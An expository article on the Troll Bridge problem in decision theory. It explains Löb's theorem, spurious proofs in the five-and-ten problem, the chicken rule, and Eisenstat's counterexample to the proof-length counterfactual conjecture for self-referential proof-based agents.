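# The Troll Bridge problem and counterfactuals that depend on an agent's trust in its own reasoning

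## The bridge, the troll and the logic needed to follow the problem

The Troll Bridge problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose between actions. Its agents are computer programs that can prove theorems about their own code, and it tests how such a program works out what would happen if it took a given action. The usual introduction is Abram Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge*. Demski credits its results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks, but is not sure, that the story of the bridge came from someone he names only as Tsvi.

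In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge watched by a troll. The troll blows up the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth +10 to the agent, being blown up is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0.

The story leaves open what makes a reason bad, so each version of the problem specifies a troll's condition, the exact test that decides whether the bridge blows up when the agent crosses. In the simplest version, the troll checks whether the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning it can prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an agent with an inconsistent logic could prove that crossing is a good idea regardless of the facts, and its reasons for crossing would be worthless.

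Mathematicians have little doubt that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent. An agent that relied on those axioms and crossed the bridge would get its +10. But agents that judge actions by what they can prove become certain that the bridge would blow up if they crossed, so they refuse to cross.

Demski does not expect anyone to meet such a troll. He argues in the comments that it is hard to tell which action a given theory of counterfactuals implies in realistic situations, so people test the theories on simple cases, even outlandish ones.

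### Programs that prove things about themselves

The agent is a program with access to its own source code. A standard trick called quining lets a program contain a complete description of itself. The agent's environment is also a program, usually called the universe, which returns a utility that depends on what the agent does. What each program outputs is therefore a mathematical question, which the agent can try to answer by proof.

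The agent needs a formal system, which is a set of axioms plus rules for deriving new statements from old ones, such that a machine can check any proof line by line. Here it uses Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. They cover adding one, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, ¬ for "not", and → for "if … then".

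Officially PA is only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to code formulas and proofs as numbers. This turns "there is a PA proof of X" into a statement of arithmetic, written □X, that can itself appear inside PA proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □X from "PA proves X", which is a claim that someone makes about PA from outside. The sentence □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent.

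Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. An agent that reasons only in PA therefore cannot establish that its own logic is consistent. A person or a stronger system may still have good grounds for concluding that PA is consistent.

### Löb's theorem

Whatever PA proves ought to be true, so one might expect PA to prove □X → X for every X. It does not. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it proves this only for statements it already proves outright:

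*If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.*

One example of X is "2 + 2 = 5", which readers discussed when Patrick LaVictoire posted *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5, so "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot even prove that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof, which is Gödel's second theorem.

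The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It uses three facts about □, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out:

- (a) If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- (b) PA proves that □(X → Y) and □X together give □Y.
- (c) PA proves □X → □□X.

The proof also needs a self-referential sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → X. S amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then X". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists for any X. Now suppose PA proves □X → X.

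1. By the construction of S, PA proves S → (□S → X).
2. Facts (a) and (b) turn this into □S → (□□S → □X).
3. Fact (c) supplies □□S whenever there is □S, so PA proves □S → □X.
4. The supposition was □X → X, so PA proves □S → X.
5. But □S → X is equivalent to S, so PA proves S.
6. By (a), PA proves □S. With step 4, it proves X.

PA can carry out this whole argument about itself, which gives the formal version □(□X → X) → □X.

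Why would anyone designing agents care? LaVictoire's answer, in the introduction that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, is that the theorem shows the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.)

The simplest case is a pair of programs called FairBots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each program can read the other's code, and FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) showed that two FairBots cooperate, even though each seems stuck waiting for a proof about the other. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate".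 If a proof of X exists, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, which makes X true. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. These FairBots search without limit, but Levine reports that Andrew Critch has a version that only searches for proofs up to a fixed length, and two copies of it also cooperate if that length is large enough.

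Here a statement comes true because programs find a proof of it and act on the proof. This is fortunate for FairBots, but the same mechanism can make an agent give up money needlessly.

### "What if I did otherwise?"

A deterministic program in a deterministic world takes exactly one action. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that asking what would happen if it took another looks ill-defined, because taking another action is logically impossible. But a program that chooses by comparing actions has to answer that question.

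Decision theorists have two main ways of reading the "if". Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by conditional expectation, the utility an agent expects after adding "I take this action" to its beliefs. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by a separate counterfactual expectation, the utility the agent thinks the action would bring about. The two can differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin, a player's cooperation is a good sign that the twin is cooperating too, but it does not influence the twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes such an act as auspicious but not efficacious. EDT counts the good sign in favour of cooperating, while CDT does not. The Troll Bridge literature uses "CDT" loosely for any theory with a separate counterfactual expectation, whether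 or not it involves physical causes.

Self-knowledge causes problems for both EDT and CDT. The probability of B given an action A is P(B and A) / P(A). If an agent is certain it will not take A, then P(A) = 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. CDT avoids the division but needs another way to construct counterfactuals. One standard method is to draw a graph of causes, cut the links leading into the agent's action and set the action directly. Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has a general way to draw the graph when the agent is a collection of transistors or neurons, with no single point labelled "action".

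An agent that works by proof can look for theorems of the form "if I take this action, my utility is u" and compare the values of u. This method can fail because, in logic, an implication with a false first half is true whatever its second half is. Once PA proves that the agent does not take an action, it also proves that the action yields 10 and that it yields 0.

### Rejecting ten dollars

The five-and-ten problem shows how this can affect an agent. The agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. A is the agent's choice, and U is the utility the universe returns, which equals the value of the bill. In *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

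One would expect the agent to find no such proof and end up with $10. But let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the agent, if it searches long enough, finds a proof with x greater than y and takes the $5.
3. So U = 5, which makes the first half of P true. A = 10 is false, which makes the second half true as well.
4. Hence P is true. PA can check all of this by going through the two programs, so PA proves □P → P.
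5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

"If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true in the logician's sense because the agent does not take the $10, and the agent does not take it because it has proved that sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, which is a valid proof that an action has a bad result, available only because the agent will not take that action. More thinking does not help, since the agent has made no mistake that it could find.

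Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example can fairly be called rigged, because it makes $5 the response to a proof and $10 the default. They instead consider an agent that accepts any proof about what the two actions lead to and takes the better action. If this agent tries short proofs first, it gets the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But if the universe is replaced with one that provably behaves the same way and is harder to predict, the genuine proof grows while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

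Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, attributes the failure to the agent's knowledge of the order in which it searches for proofs. The agent looks for a separate proof about each action. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA proves that it does not take the $10, and therefore that taking the $10 yields 0. If the agent finds this spurious proof before the proof that taking the $10 yields 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. So "provably takes the $5" implies "takes the $5". If PA can prove this implication, then by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes the $5. This requires PA to prove that the agent finds the spurious proof first, so the agent must know a good deal about its search order. Without that requirement, the same reasoning would also show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

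Real agents are never quite sure what they will do, because hardware can fail, but this uncertainty doesn't ensure that they judge their options correctly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits, and an agent with damaged circuits would go on to do many other foolish things. Going right therefore looks terrible, so the agent always goes left. The calculation never divides by zero, because the chance of going right is small but real, yet the agent learns nothing about the right-hand path. It judges going right by what that would reveal about its own condition, and agents at the troll's bridge do something very similar.

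### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a patch, which Benson-Tilsen describes, called the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent looks for proofs about utility, it checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the agent will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action at once.

Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would find the proof and take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, then, no such proof exists. This also blocks the derivation of the spurious proof. "PA proves that the agent takes the $5" still implies that PA proves it does not take the $10, but the agent now responds to that proof by taking the $10. The derivation can therefore no longer show that the agent takes the $5 if PA proves that it does, and Löb's theorem requires that implication. The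 agent finds only genuine proofs and takes the $10.

So the rule is a threat that the agent never has to carry out, because PA proves only truths. But the agent cannot prove that it will never have to carry out the threat, since PA does not prove even its own consistency. Benson-Tilsen worries that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and finds it unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

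Some proof-based agents get much the same protection without an explicit rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe one that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves to lead to the outcome it is considering. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which is impossible if PA proves only truths, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome, which does no harm. Benja Fallenstein explains in the post *Third-person counterfactuals* that this agent can sometimes prove that it will not take an action, but only when it gets the best outcome anyway.

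The protection does not extend to judging other programs. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the same procedure to work out what a program that always picks Low should have picked. High is the best option and Med is second. PA proves that the program does not pick Med, so it also proves that if the program picks Med, it gets the best outcome. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

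Benson-Tilsen proved that one class of simple agents cannot protect themselves in any less awkward way. These agents have finitely many actions and a complete description of the universe, whose payoff depends only on the action taken. They also have an oracle that correctly determines whether PA proves any given statement. For each action, the agent goes through a fixed list of possible utilities in order and records the first one that PA proves to follow from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

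Such an agent can go wrong only by writing down a false figure for an action, and this happens only if PA has proved two different payoffs for that action. PA then proves that the agent does not take the action, so it also proves that taking the action would yield any figure on the list, including the first. The agent's choice can therefore depend on which figures come first. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would write down 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so would not take the $10. Because PA can prove this conditional, Löb's theorem implies that PA proves the agent does not take the $10, and the agent ends up with $5.

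If infinity comes first on both lists, the agent would assign infinity to any action that PA refutes. It would take any action with that figure, and since no action has an infinite payoff, PA would have proved a falsehood. PA proves no falsehoods, so no action is assigned infinity, and every figure the agent writes down is the true payoff. Benson-Tilsen showed that starting every list with infinity, or with the highest possible utility, is the only search order that guarantees the best available action whatever the payoffs are.

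Benson-Tilsen calls this search order analogous to Nesov's rule because it also makes an agent take an action if it proves that it won't. The theorem covers agents that use only deduction and know their own search order. He claims only "some small evidence" that agents who see every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to impair their self-knowledge in this way. If he is right, this is awkward, because the chicken rule causes its own problems in Troll Bridge when agents reason with probabilities.

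## An agent that acts only on proof

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski first considers an agent that fails the problem even though it has a defence against spurious proofs. He calls it a proof-based agent, and older posts call it modal UDT or MUDT. Like the agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe, it searches the possible outcomes from best to worst, so it takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem without an explicit chicken rule.

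### The bridge and the agent as programs

The universe is a program that returns the agent's utility, U:

```
U():
   if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:   return -10
   if the agent crosses and PA is consistent:     return +10
   if the agent stays:                            return 0
```

The agent is a list of searches for proofs. This version follows a transcription that a reader posted in the comments:

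```
A():
   1   if PA proves "cross → U = +10":         cross
   2   else if PA proves "stay → U = +10":     stay
   3   else if PA proves "cross → U = 0":      cross
   4   else if PA proves "stay → U = 0":       stay
   5   else:                                   stay
```

The agent tries every pairing of an action with a utility, whatever the problem, so its procedure includes lines 2 and 3 even though staying never yields +10 and crossing never yields 0.

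The code is idealised, because no ordinary program can correctly answer "does PA prove this?" for every statement, including those PA doesn't prove. Another reader asked how anyone can draw conclusions from such an agent's source code, given that no program can decide for every program whether it stops (the halting problem). Someone replied that particular cases can still have provable answers, and gave the example of FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

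### The derivation

Let C be the sentence "the agent crosses", and let X be the sentence "C → U = −10", which means that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. The following argument takes place inside PA and uses facts (a), (b) and (c) about □, which are the ones used in the proof of Löb's theorem.

1. Suppose □X, that is, PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
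3. The agent's code has only two lines that make it cross, lines 1 and 3. So PA proves either "C → U = +10" or "C → U = 0".
4. By step 1, PA also proves "C → U = −10". U cannot have two values at once, so by fact (b) PA proves ¬C.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent: □⊥.
6. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so by the universe's code U = −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, U = −10. That is X. So, given step 1, X follows: □X → X.
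8. PA has now proved □X → X with no assumptions left over. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Provided that PA proves only truths, the agent gets to line 4, where it finds the easy proof that staying gives 0, and it stays off the bridge. If PA also proved "C → U = +10", the agent would cross at line 1, but the two proofs together would prove that it does not cross, so PA would have proved something false. The same argument rules out a proof of "C → U = 0" at line 3. At line 2, the agent would stay if it found a proof that staying gives +10. But staying gives 0, so that proof would also prove that the agent crosses, which would be false.

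Step 5 needs more support than *Troll Bridge* gives it. The post infers an inconsistency directly from the two conflicting figures, but PA has proved only two conditionals, "if the agent crosses, U = +10" and "if the agent crosses, U = −10", not that +10 = −10. Together, the conditionals imply that the agent does not cross, and a system can prove that without contradicting itself, even if it is false.

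A reader who got stuck at this step worked out the rest in the comments. The missing piece is that PA must also prove that the agent *does* cross:

- PA proves ¬C, so it proves "C → U = +10", because an implication with a false first half is true.
- By fact (c), PA proves that it has a proof of "C → U = +10".
- PA can verify from line 1 of the code that if such a proof exists, the agent crosses. So PA proves C.
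- PA proves both C and ¬C, which is a contradiction.

This follows from the agent's built-in chicken rule, which makes it cross if there is a proof that it will not. PA can prove this from the agent's code. The rule protects the agent from spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but here it allows the argument to go from "PA proves that the agent stays" to "PA is inconsistent".

Demski's post also makes the assumptions in a different order. It first assumes that the agent crosses, then that PA proves X, and it applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter, whom Demski calls Stuart, objected that the theorem can't be used this way. Löb's theorem concerns what PA proves outright. If it also worked under an assumption, one could infer "A → B" from "A → (□B → B)" for any A and B. If A is the sentence □B → B, the premise is trivial and the conclusion is (□B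 → B) → B. When B is ⊥, that conclusion is equivalent to the statement that PA is inconsistent, so PA would prove its own inconsistency.

The argument above avoids the difficulty by applying Löb's theorem only after step 7, where the supposition that the agent crosses ends and becomes the first half of X.

### The same result from an equation

The same result follows for the simpler agent in Sam Eisenstat's 2015 post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where the problem originated. This agent searches for only one proof. In the bridge version, it crosses if PA proves that crossing gives +10, and otherwise it stays. It does not need a second search because the value of staying is obvious from the start.

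If this agent crosses, it gets +10 exactly when PA is consistent. So "crossing gives +10" amounts to C → ¬□⊥, and the agent's code amounts to

C ↔ □(C → ¬□⊥).

This is an equation whose unknown is a sentence. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that such equations have solutions whenever the unknown appears only inside a □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their theorem as showing, in essence, that self-reference is not really necessary, because some sentence that does not mention C can replace it. The solution is also unique, in the sense that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Benja Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* adds that uniqueness holds for every sentence of arithmetic that satisfies the equation, including sentences about what a program does. It is therefore enough to guess a solution and check it.

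The guess is C ↔ □⊥. Substituting □⊥ for C on the right-hand side gives □(□⊥ → ¬□⊥). The part in brackets is equivalent to ¬□⊥, because a sentence that implies its own negation is false. The right-hand side is therefore equivalent to □¬□⊥, "PA proves that PA is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA can prove about itself, this holds only if PA is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including its own consistency. So the right-hand side is equivalent to □⊥, and the guess is correct, which means the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

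The same conclusion follows without the theorem about equations. Suppose the agent crosses. Then it found a proof that crossing gives +10. PA can prove that this proof exists, and therefore that the agent crosses. Since PA also proves that crossing gives +10, it proves that the agent gets +10, and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Eisenstat gives much the same argument by contradiction. He adds to PA the claim that the agent takes the risky action and escapes the bad outcome, and shows that the enlarged system proves its own consistency. The enlarged system must then be inconsistent, so PA refutes the claim.

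The five-line agent satisfies C ↔ □⊥ too. PA proves that if the agent crosses, U = −10, and the universe returns −10 only when PA is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including "C → U = +10", so line 1 would make the agent cross.

### Refusing to cross and expecting disaster

The derivation shows that the agent stays off the bridge and that it proves crossing would be fatal. Demski finds only the proof paradoxical. An agent that acts only on proof cannot be expected to trust a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic, because it has no proof of that consistency. Staying off guarantees it a payoff of 0.

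But with this kind of caution, the agent would find no proof that crossing gets +10 and no proof that it gets −10. PA is in the same position with a simpler program, which crosses without searching for proofs. PA proves that this program crosses, and that it gets −10 if and only if PA is inconsistent. If PA proves only truths, it proves neither its consistency nor its inconsistency, so it leaves the outcome open, though the outcome is in fact +10. By contrast, PA proves that if the agent that searches for proofs before deciding crosses the same bridge, that agent gets −10.

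This also differs from the five-and-ten problem, in which PA proved that the agent would not take the $10 and could therefore prove any consequence of taking it. Here PA does not prove that the agent stays. Staying is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, so a proof that the agent stays would be a proof of consistency. PA does not rule out that the agent crosses, but it does rule out that the agent crosses and survives. The agent therefore has a proof of −10 and no proof of +10, and a defence that only prevents it from proving its own choice does not help.

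Stuart doubted that anyone could call the agent's counterfactual reasoning crazy, since Löb's theorem shows that a proof of X exists but not what it looks like. Demski answered that this agent evaluates actions by their provable consequences, so whatever it can prove about crossing is its counterfactual, however the proof runs. For the single-search agent, the proof is the short argument above, which goes from crossing to a proof of consistency to an inconsistency. Demski objects that the agent ought to be uncertain, and that it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing a bridge.

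### Does the default action matter?

Stuart's main objection concerned the last line of the code. He argued that the derivation no longer works if the agent crosses when its searches fail, and that an argument that depends so heavily on one line of a program is suspect. He thought the original code builds in the claim "if I cross, I am consistent", because the agent can cross only after proving that it will get +10 or 0.

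The change makes no difference to the five-line agent. PA proves directly from the universe's code that staying gives 0, so the agent always stops by line 4 and never reaches line 5. Stuart's objection does hold for the single-search agent. With "otherwise cross" in place of "otherwise stay", that agent crosses regardless of what it proves. PA can't prove what the result will be, and the agent gets +10.

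Demski replies, first, that if an agent reasons sensibly only under some settings of its default action, its designer must choose the right setting before knowing what problems the agent will face, which he thinks is impossible. Second, the troll is meant to punish crossing for a bad reason, and "my searches failed" is a bad reason, so the troll could blow up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent reached its default line. Demski concedes that he could then no longer accuse the agent of acting as though it controlled the consistency of PA. He still objects that the agent would judge crossing to be bad because crossing would be a sign of its own insanity, and that it would reach this judgement by a circular argument. He says he has not checked this variant in detail.

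The reply is weaker than it sounds for the single-search agent that crosses by default. To be safe from the new troll, this agent would have to cross because it had proved that crossing gives +10. Since PA proves that the agent crosses, such a proof would again amount to a proof that PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent finds no such proof, crosses by default and gets −10. PA correctly proves this outcome. The example therefore shows that a troll can punish this agent, but not that a mistaken conclusion that crossing is bad keeps the agent off the bridge.

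A more natural way to build an agent that crosses by default is to have it cross *unless* it proves that crossing gives −10. Such an agent sounds bold, since it needs a proof of disaster to hold it back. Let D be "the agent does not cross". Crossing gives −10 exactly when PA is inconsistent, so "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is equivalent to "either the agent does not cross or PA is inconsistent". With the original troll, the code becomes

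D ↔ □(D ∨ □⊥),

where ∨ means "or". If PA proves D, then it certainly proves D ∨ □⊥, and by the equation the agent does not cross. So PA proves □D → D, and Löb's theorem gives D. The bold agent stays at home.

However, the agent would refuse to cross even without the troll. Suppose that the bridge is perfectly safe and crossing always pays +10. "If the agent crosses, it gets −10" is then true only if the agent does not cross, so the equation becomes D ↔ □D, which makes D equivalent to its own provability. Leon Henkin asked about such sentences in 1952, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb proved his theorem in answering him. The theorem implies that all such sentences are provable, so the agent refuses to cross the safe bridge. Its refusal rests on a spurious proof of the sort that Benson-Tilsen studied, and it needs a chicken rule.

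With the rule added, the agent crosses the safe bridge. Only a proof that crossing gives −10 could keep the agent back, any such proof would yield a proof that it does not cross, and the rule would then send it across. On the troll's bridge the Löbian argument returns:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. That proof would normally have kept the agent off the bridge, so the chicken rule must have made it cross. PA therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
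3. PA can verify that such a proof makes the agent cross, so PA also proves that it crosses.
4. PA is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up.

As before, Löb's theorem then gives a proof that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross. The default action is to cross, the troll is the original one, and the agent handles safe bridges correctly. This answers Stuart better than a new troll does, because the certainty of disaster does not depend on a cautious default.

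Stuart also proposed a more general agent, which goes through all possible utilities from highest to lowest, including −10, and tries every action at each one. Demski replied that the search never reaches −10, because it is easy to prove that staying gives 0. An agent that crosses must therefore have found a proof that crossing gives at least 0, and the derivation continues as usual. Stuart agreed. The order in which the agent tries its actions matters a great deal, though both of them took it to be unimportant.

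Suppose the agent tries staying before crossing at each utility, which means swapping lines 1 and 2 of the code, and also lines 3 and 4. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that staying gives +10, so the first search succeeds and the agent stays. The agent therefore crosses only if PA is consistent, in which case the bridge is safe. PA proves this from the code, and so proves that crossing gives +10. The agent finds the proof, crosses and gets +10. Step 5 of the derivation fails because the agent might stay at its first search, so a proof that it does not cross no longer guarantees a proof that it does.

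An agent that acts only on proof can therefore cross a bridge whose safety depends on its own logic, if its code stops it from crossing whenever that logic is inconsistent. A small change to the troll's condition stops this agent as well. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses even though PA proves that it will not. Step 4 of the derivation gives this condition directly, without first deriving an inconsistency. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that crossing is fatal, so the agent does not cross. A program that simply crossed would still be safe from this troll, as long as PA is consistent.

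### Stronger axioms

If the agent fails because PA does not prove its own consistency, one possible fix is to add that consistency as an axiom. Let PA₁ be PA together with the sentence ¬□⊥, and let the five-line agent search for proofs in PA₁ instead of PA. The troll still checks whether PA is inconsistent. The new axiom rules that out, so PA₁ proves in one step that crossing gives +10. The agent crosses at line 1 and is safe, since PA is in fact consistent.

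The equation for the single-search agent confirms this. PA₁ proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from the extra axiom, so the agent's code becomes C ↔ □(¬□⊥ → (C → ¬□⊥)). The formula inside the outer □ is a tautology, so PA proves it and also proves that the agent crosses. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only stops PA₁ from proving its own consistency.

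But in the story the troll objects to agents whose *own* logic is unsound, and this agent's logic is now PA₁. A troll that follows the spirit of the story will blow up the bridge if PA₁ is inconsistent. Write ■ for "provable in PA₁". The single-search agent's equation is then

C ↔ ■(C → ¬■⊥),

which is the old equation with ■ in place of □. The question is whether ■ obeys the same laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's and Löb's laws of provability do not belong to PA alone. The same logic holds for any system that contains a modest part of arithmetic and proves no false statement of a certain simple kind, namely that there is a number with some property that can be checked by a bounded calculation. PA₁ qualifies if PA proves only truths. So the solution is C ↔ ■⊥, and the agent is once more certain that crossing would be fatal. The derivation for the five-line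 agent carries over in the same way.

The next system, PA₂, adds the consistency of PA₁ as an axiom. An agent using PA₂ crosses both of the earlier bridges, but a troll that tests PA₂ stops it. Combining all the axioms in this series into a single system doesn't solve the problem, because a machine could still list them. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to the combined system too, and the troll can test that system.

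The mismatch helps only when the agent reasons in the stronger theory. An agent that reasons in PA still refuses to cross if the troll tests PA₁. To prove the bridge safe, it would have to prove PA₁ consistent, and since PA₁ contains PA, this would also prove PA consistent.

If the troll's test is fixed in advance and checks only the consistency of a system that is in fact consistent, there is always a true axiom that gets the five-line agent across. To supply that axiom, the designer must know which system the troll will test and trust that system on grounds that the agent's original logic does not provide. If the troll instead tests whatever system the agent uses, each new axiom also changes the test.

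## Why the problem was invented: counterfactuals defined by short proofs

Eisenstat devised the earliest version of the problem, which had no troll or bridge, in 2015 as a counterexample to a conjecture about counterfactuals. Demski confirms in *Troll Bridge* that this was its original purpose. The conjecture was meant to distinguish an action's real consequences from spurious ones by comparing the lengths of proofs.

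### The conjecture

Scott Garrabrant made the conjecture at a workshop on decision theory in Berkeley on 4–6 May 2015. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists nine participants, among them Eisenstat, Fallenstein and LaVictoire. For any two sentences A and B, Garrabrant conjectured:

*If the shortest proof of A → B is much shorter than the shortest proof of A → ¬B, then B is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of A.*

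When PA refutes A, it proves both A → B and A → ¬B, so provability alone cannot show which of them describes what would have happened, but proof length might. Suppose a program takes a $5 bill after a long calculation. The statement "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" has a short proof from the universe's code. Proving "if it takes the $10, it does not get $10" requires showing that the program doesn't take the $10, which may mean working through the whole calculation.

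At first, most participants thought the conjecture could not be right, but they failed to find a good counterexample. After many attempts, they nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

Spurious proofs don't provide a counterexample to the conjecture, because a spurious proof of A → B works by refuting A. Once A is refuted, A → ¬B follows just as quickly, so neither sentence has a much shorter proof than the other and the conjecture doesn't imply that either is a correct counterfactual. This is close to what the chicken rule does for an agent, and Demski describes proof-length counterfactuals as essentially a generalisation of chicken rules. A counterexample needs a proof that derives the wrong consequence from A without refuting A.

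Garrabrant left three of the conjecture's terms undefined on purpose. He explained "legitimate counterfactual consequence" only by examples. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor leaves one of two boxes empty if it expects the player to take both. "The box is empty" is then a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", whatever the player actually does. He suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until someone found a counterexample. He also declined to fix a proof system. If he had chosen PA, someone might have offered a counterexample in which PA has no proof of the right consequence, but people believe it because a stronger system has a short proof.

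The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, and its converse looks false. Subtracting 63 from both sides of the false equation 52 × 63 = 3126 gives 51 × 63 = 3063, which seems a fair consequence of that equation. But multiplying out 52 × 63 refutes the equation almost as quickly, so the opposite conclusion also has a short proof and the conjecture does not apply.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

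Eisenstat first gave his counterexample in a comment, using an agent with an explicit chicken rule. He then simplified it for *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The simpler version is the single-search agent's Troll Bridge problem with different payoffs. The risky action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and the safe action yields 5.

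Let R be "the agent takes the risky action". As in the Troll Bridge problem, PA proves that R is equivalent to □⊥, and therefore that R → U = 0. The conjecture compares this with R → U ≠ 0, which PA does not prove at all. Given the equivalence, a proof of R → U ≠ 0 would let PA prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

If one sentence has a proof and another has none, the first counts as having the "much shorter" proof, however that phrase is defined. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken the risky action, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Intuitively, PA would still have been consistent, and the agent would have got 10. Eisenstat allows that someone might be unsure and give both outcomes some probability, but he finds it surprising that a notion of counterfactual should make the less intuitive one *certain*.

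The workshop had also discussed whether counterfactuals should be relative to a state of knowledge. If they should be, "the agent would get 0" may be the right counterfactual for someone who reasons only in PA, because people know that PA is consistent but PA does not prove it. Eisenstat considered this defence in his comment and was not convinced. Ignorance would explain why reasoning in PA gave no conclusion about the risky action, but not why it gives a definite and wrong one.

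### A version with a limited search

One could object that a sentence with no proof has no shortest proof to compare. Eisenstat's post deals with this by limiting the search. The agent now takes the risky action only if it finds a PA proof *of length at most n* that the action yields 10.

PA still proves R → U = 0 by the same short argument, without going through the candidate proofs one by one. The bound n appears in the argument only as a number, which takes about log n digits to write, so the length of the proof is O(log n). Raising the bound from a million to a trillion adds six digits wherever the number occurs.

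This time PA also proves R → U ≠ 0. The search is finite, so PA can prove that it fails and that the agent therefore doesn't take the risky action. But if PA is consistent, any proof of this correct counterfactual is longer than about n, while the misleading proof has a length of about log n. The risky action can yield only 0 or 10, so R → U ≠ 0 is nearly the same sentence as R → U = 10, which the agent is looking for. If that sentence had a proof within the bound, the agent would find it and take the risky action, and PA would then prove both that the agent gets 10 and that it gets 0.

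The conjecture still fails under a stricter reading of "much shorter", because a designer can pick an enormous bound with a brief definition, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, and the misleading proof only has to include that definition.

### Fallenstein's problem

Fallenstein had already published a related problem and pointed out that it also refutes the conjecture. In her version, the safe action again yields 5. The risky action yields 10, or 0 if PA proves that the agent does not take it. One version of the troll uses the same test, blowing up the bridge if the agent crosses even though PA proves that it will not. The agent again searches for proofs about the payoffs from best to worst.

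PA proves R → □¬R by the same Löbian argument as at the bridge. That is, PA proves that if the agent takes the risky action, then PA proves that it doesn't. So PA proves that the risky action yields 0, and the agent settles for 5, although a program that simply took the risky action would get 10. PA has no proof that the risky action yields 10 for the reasoning agent, since the agent would have acted on such a proof. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would get 0 if it took the risky action.

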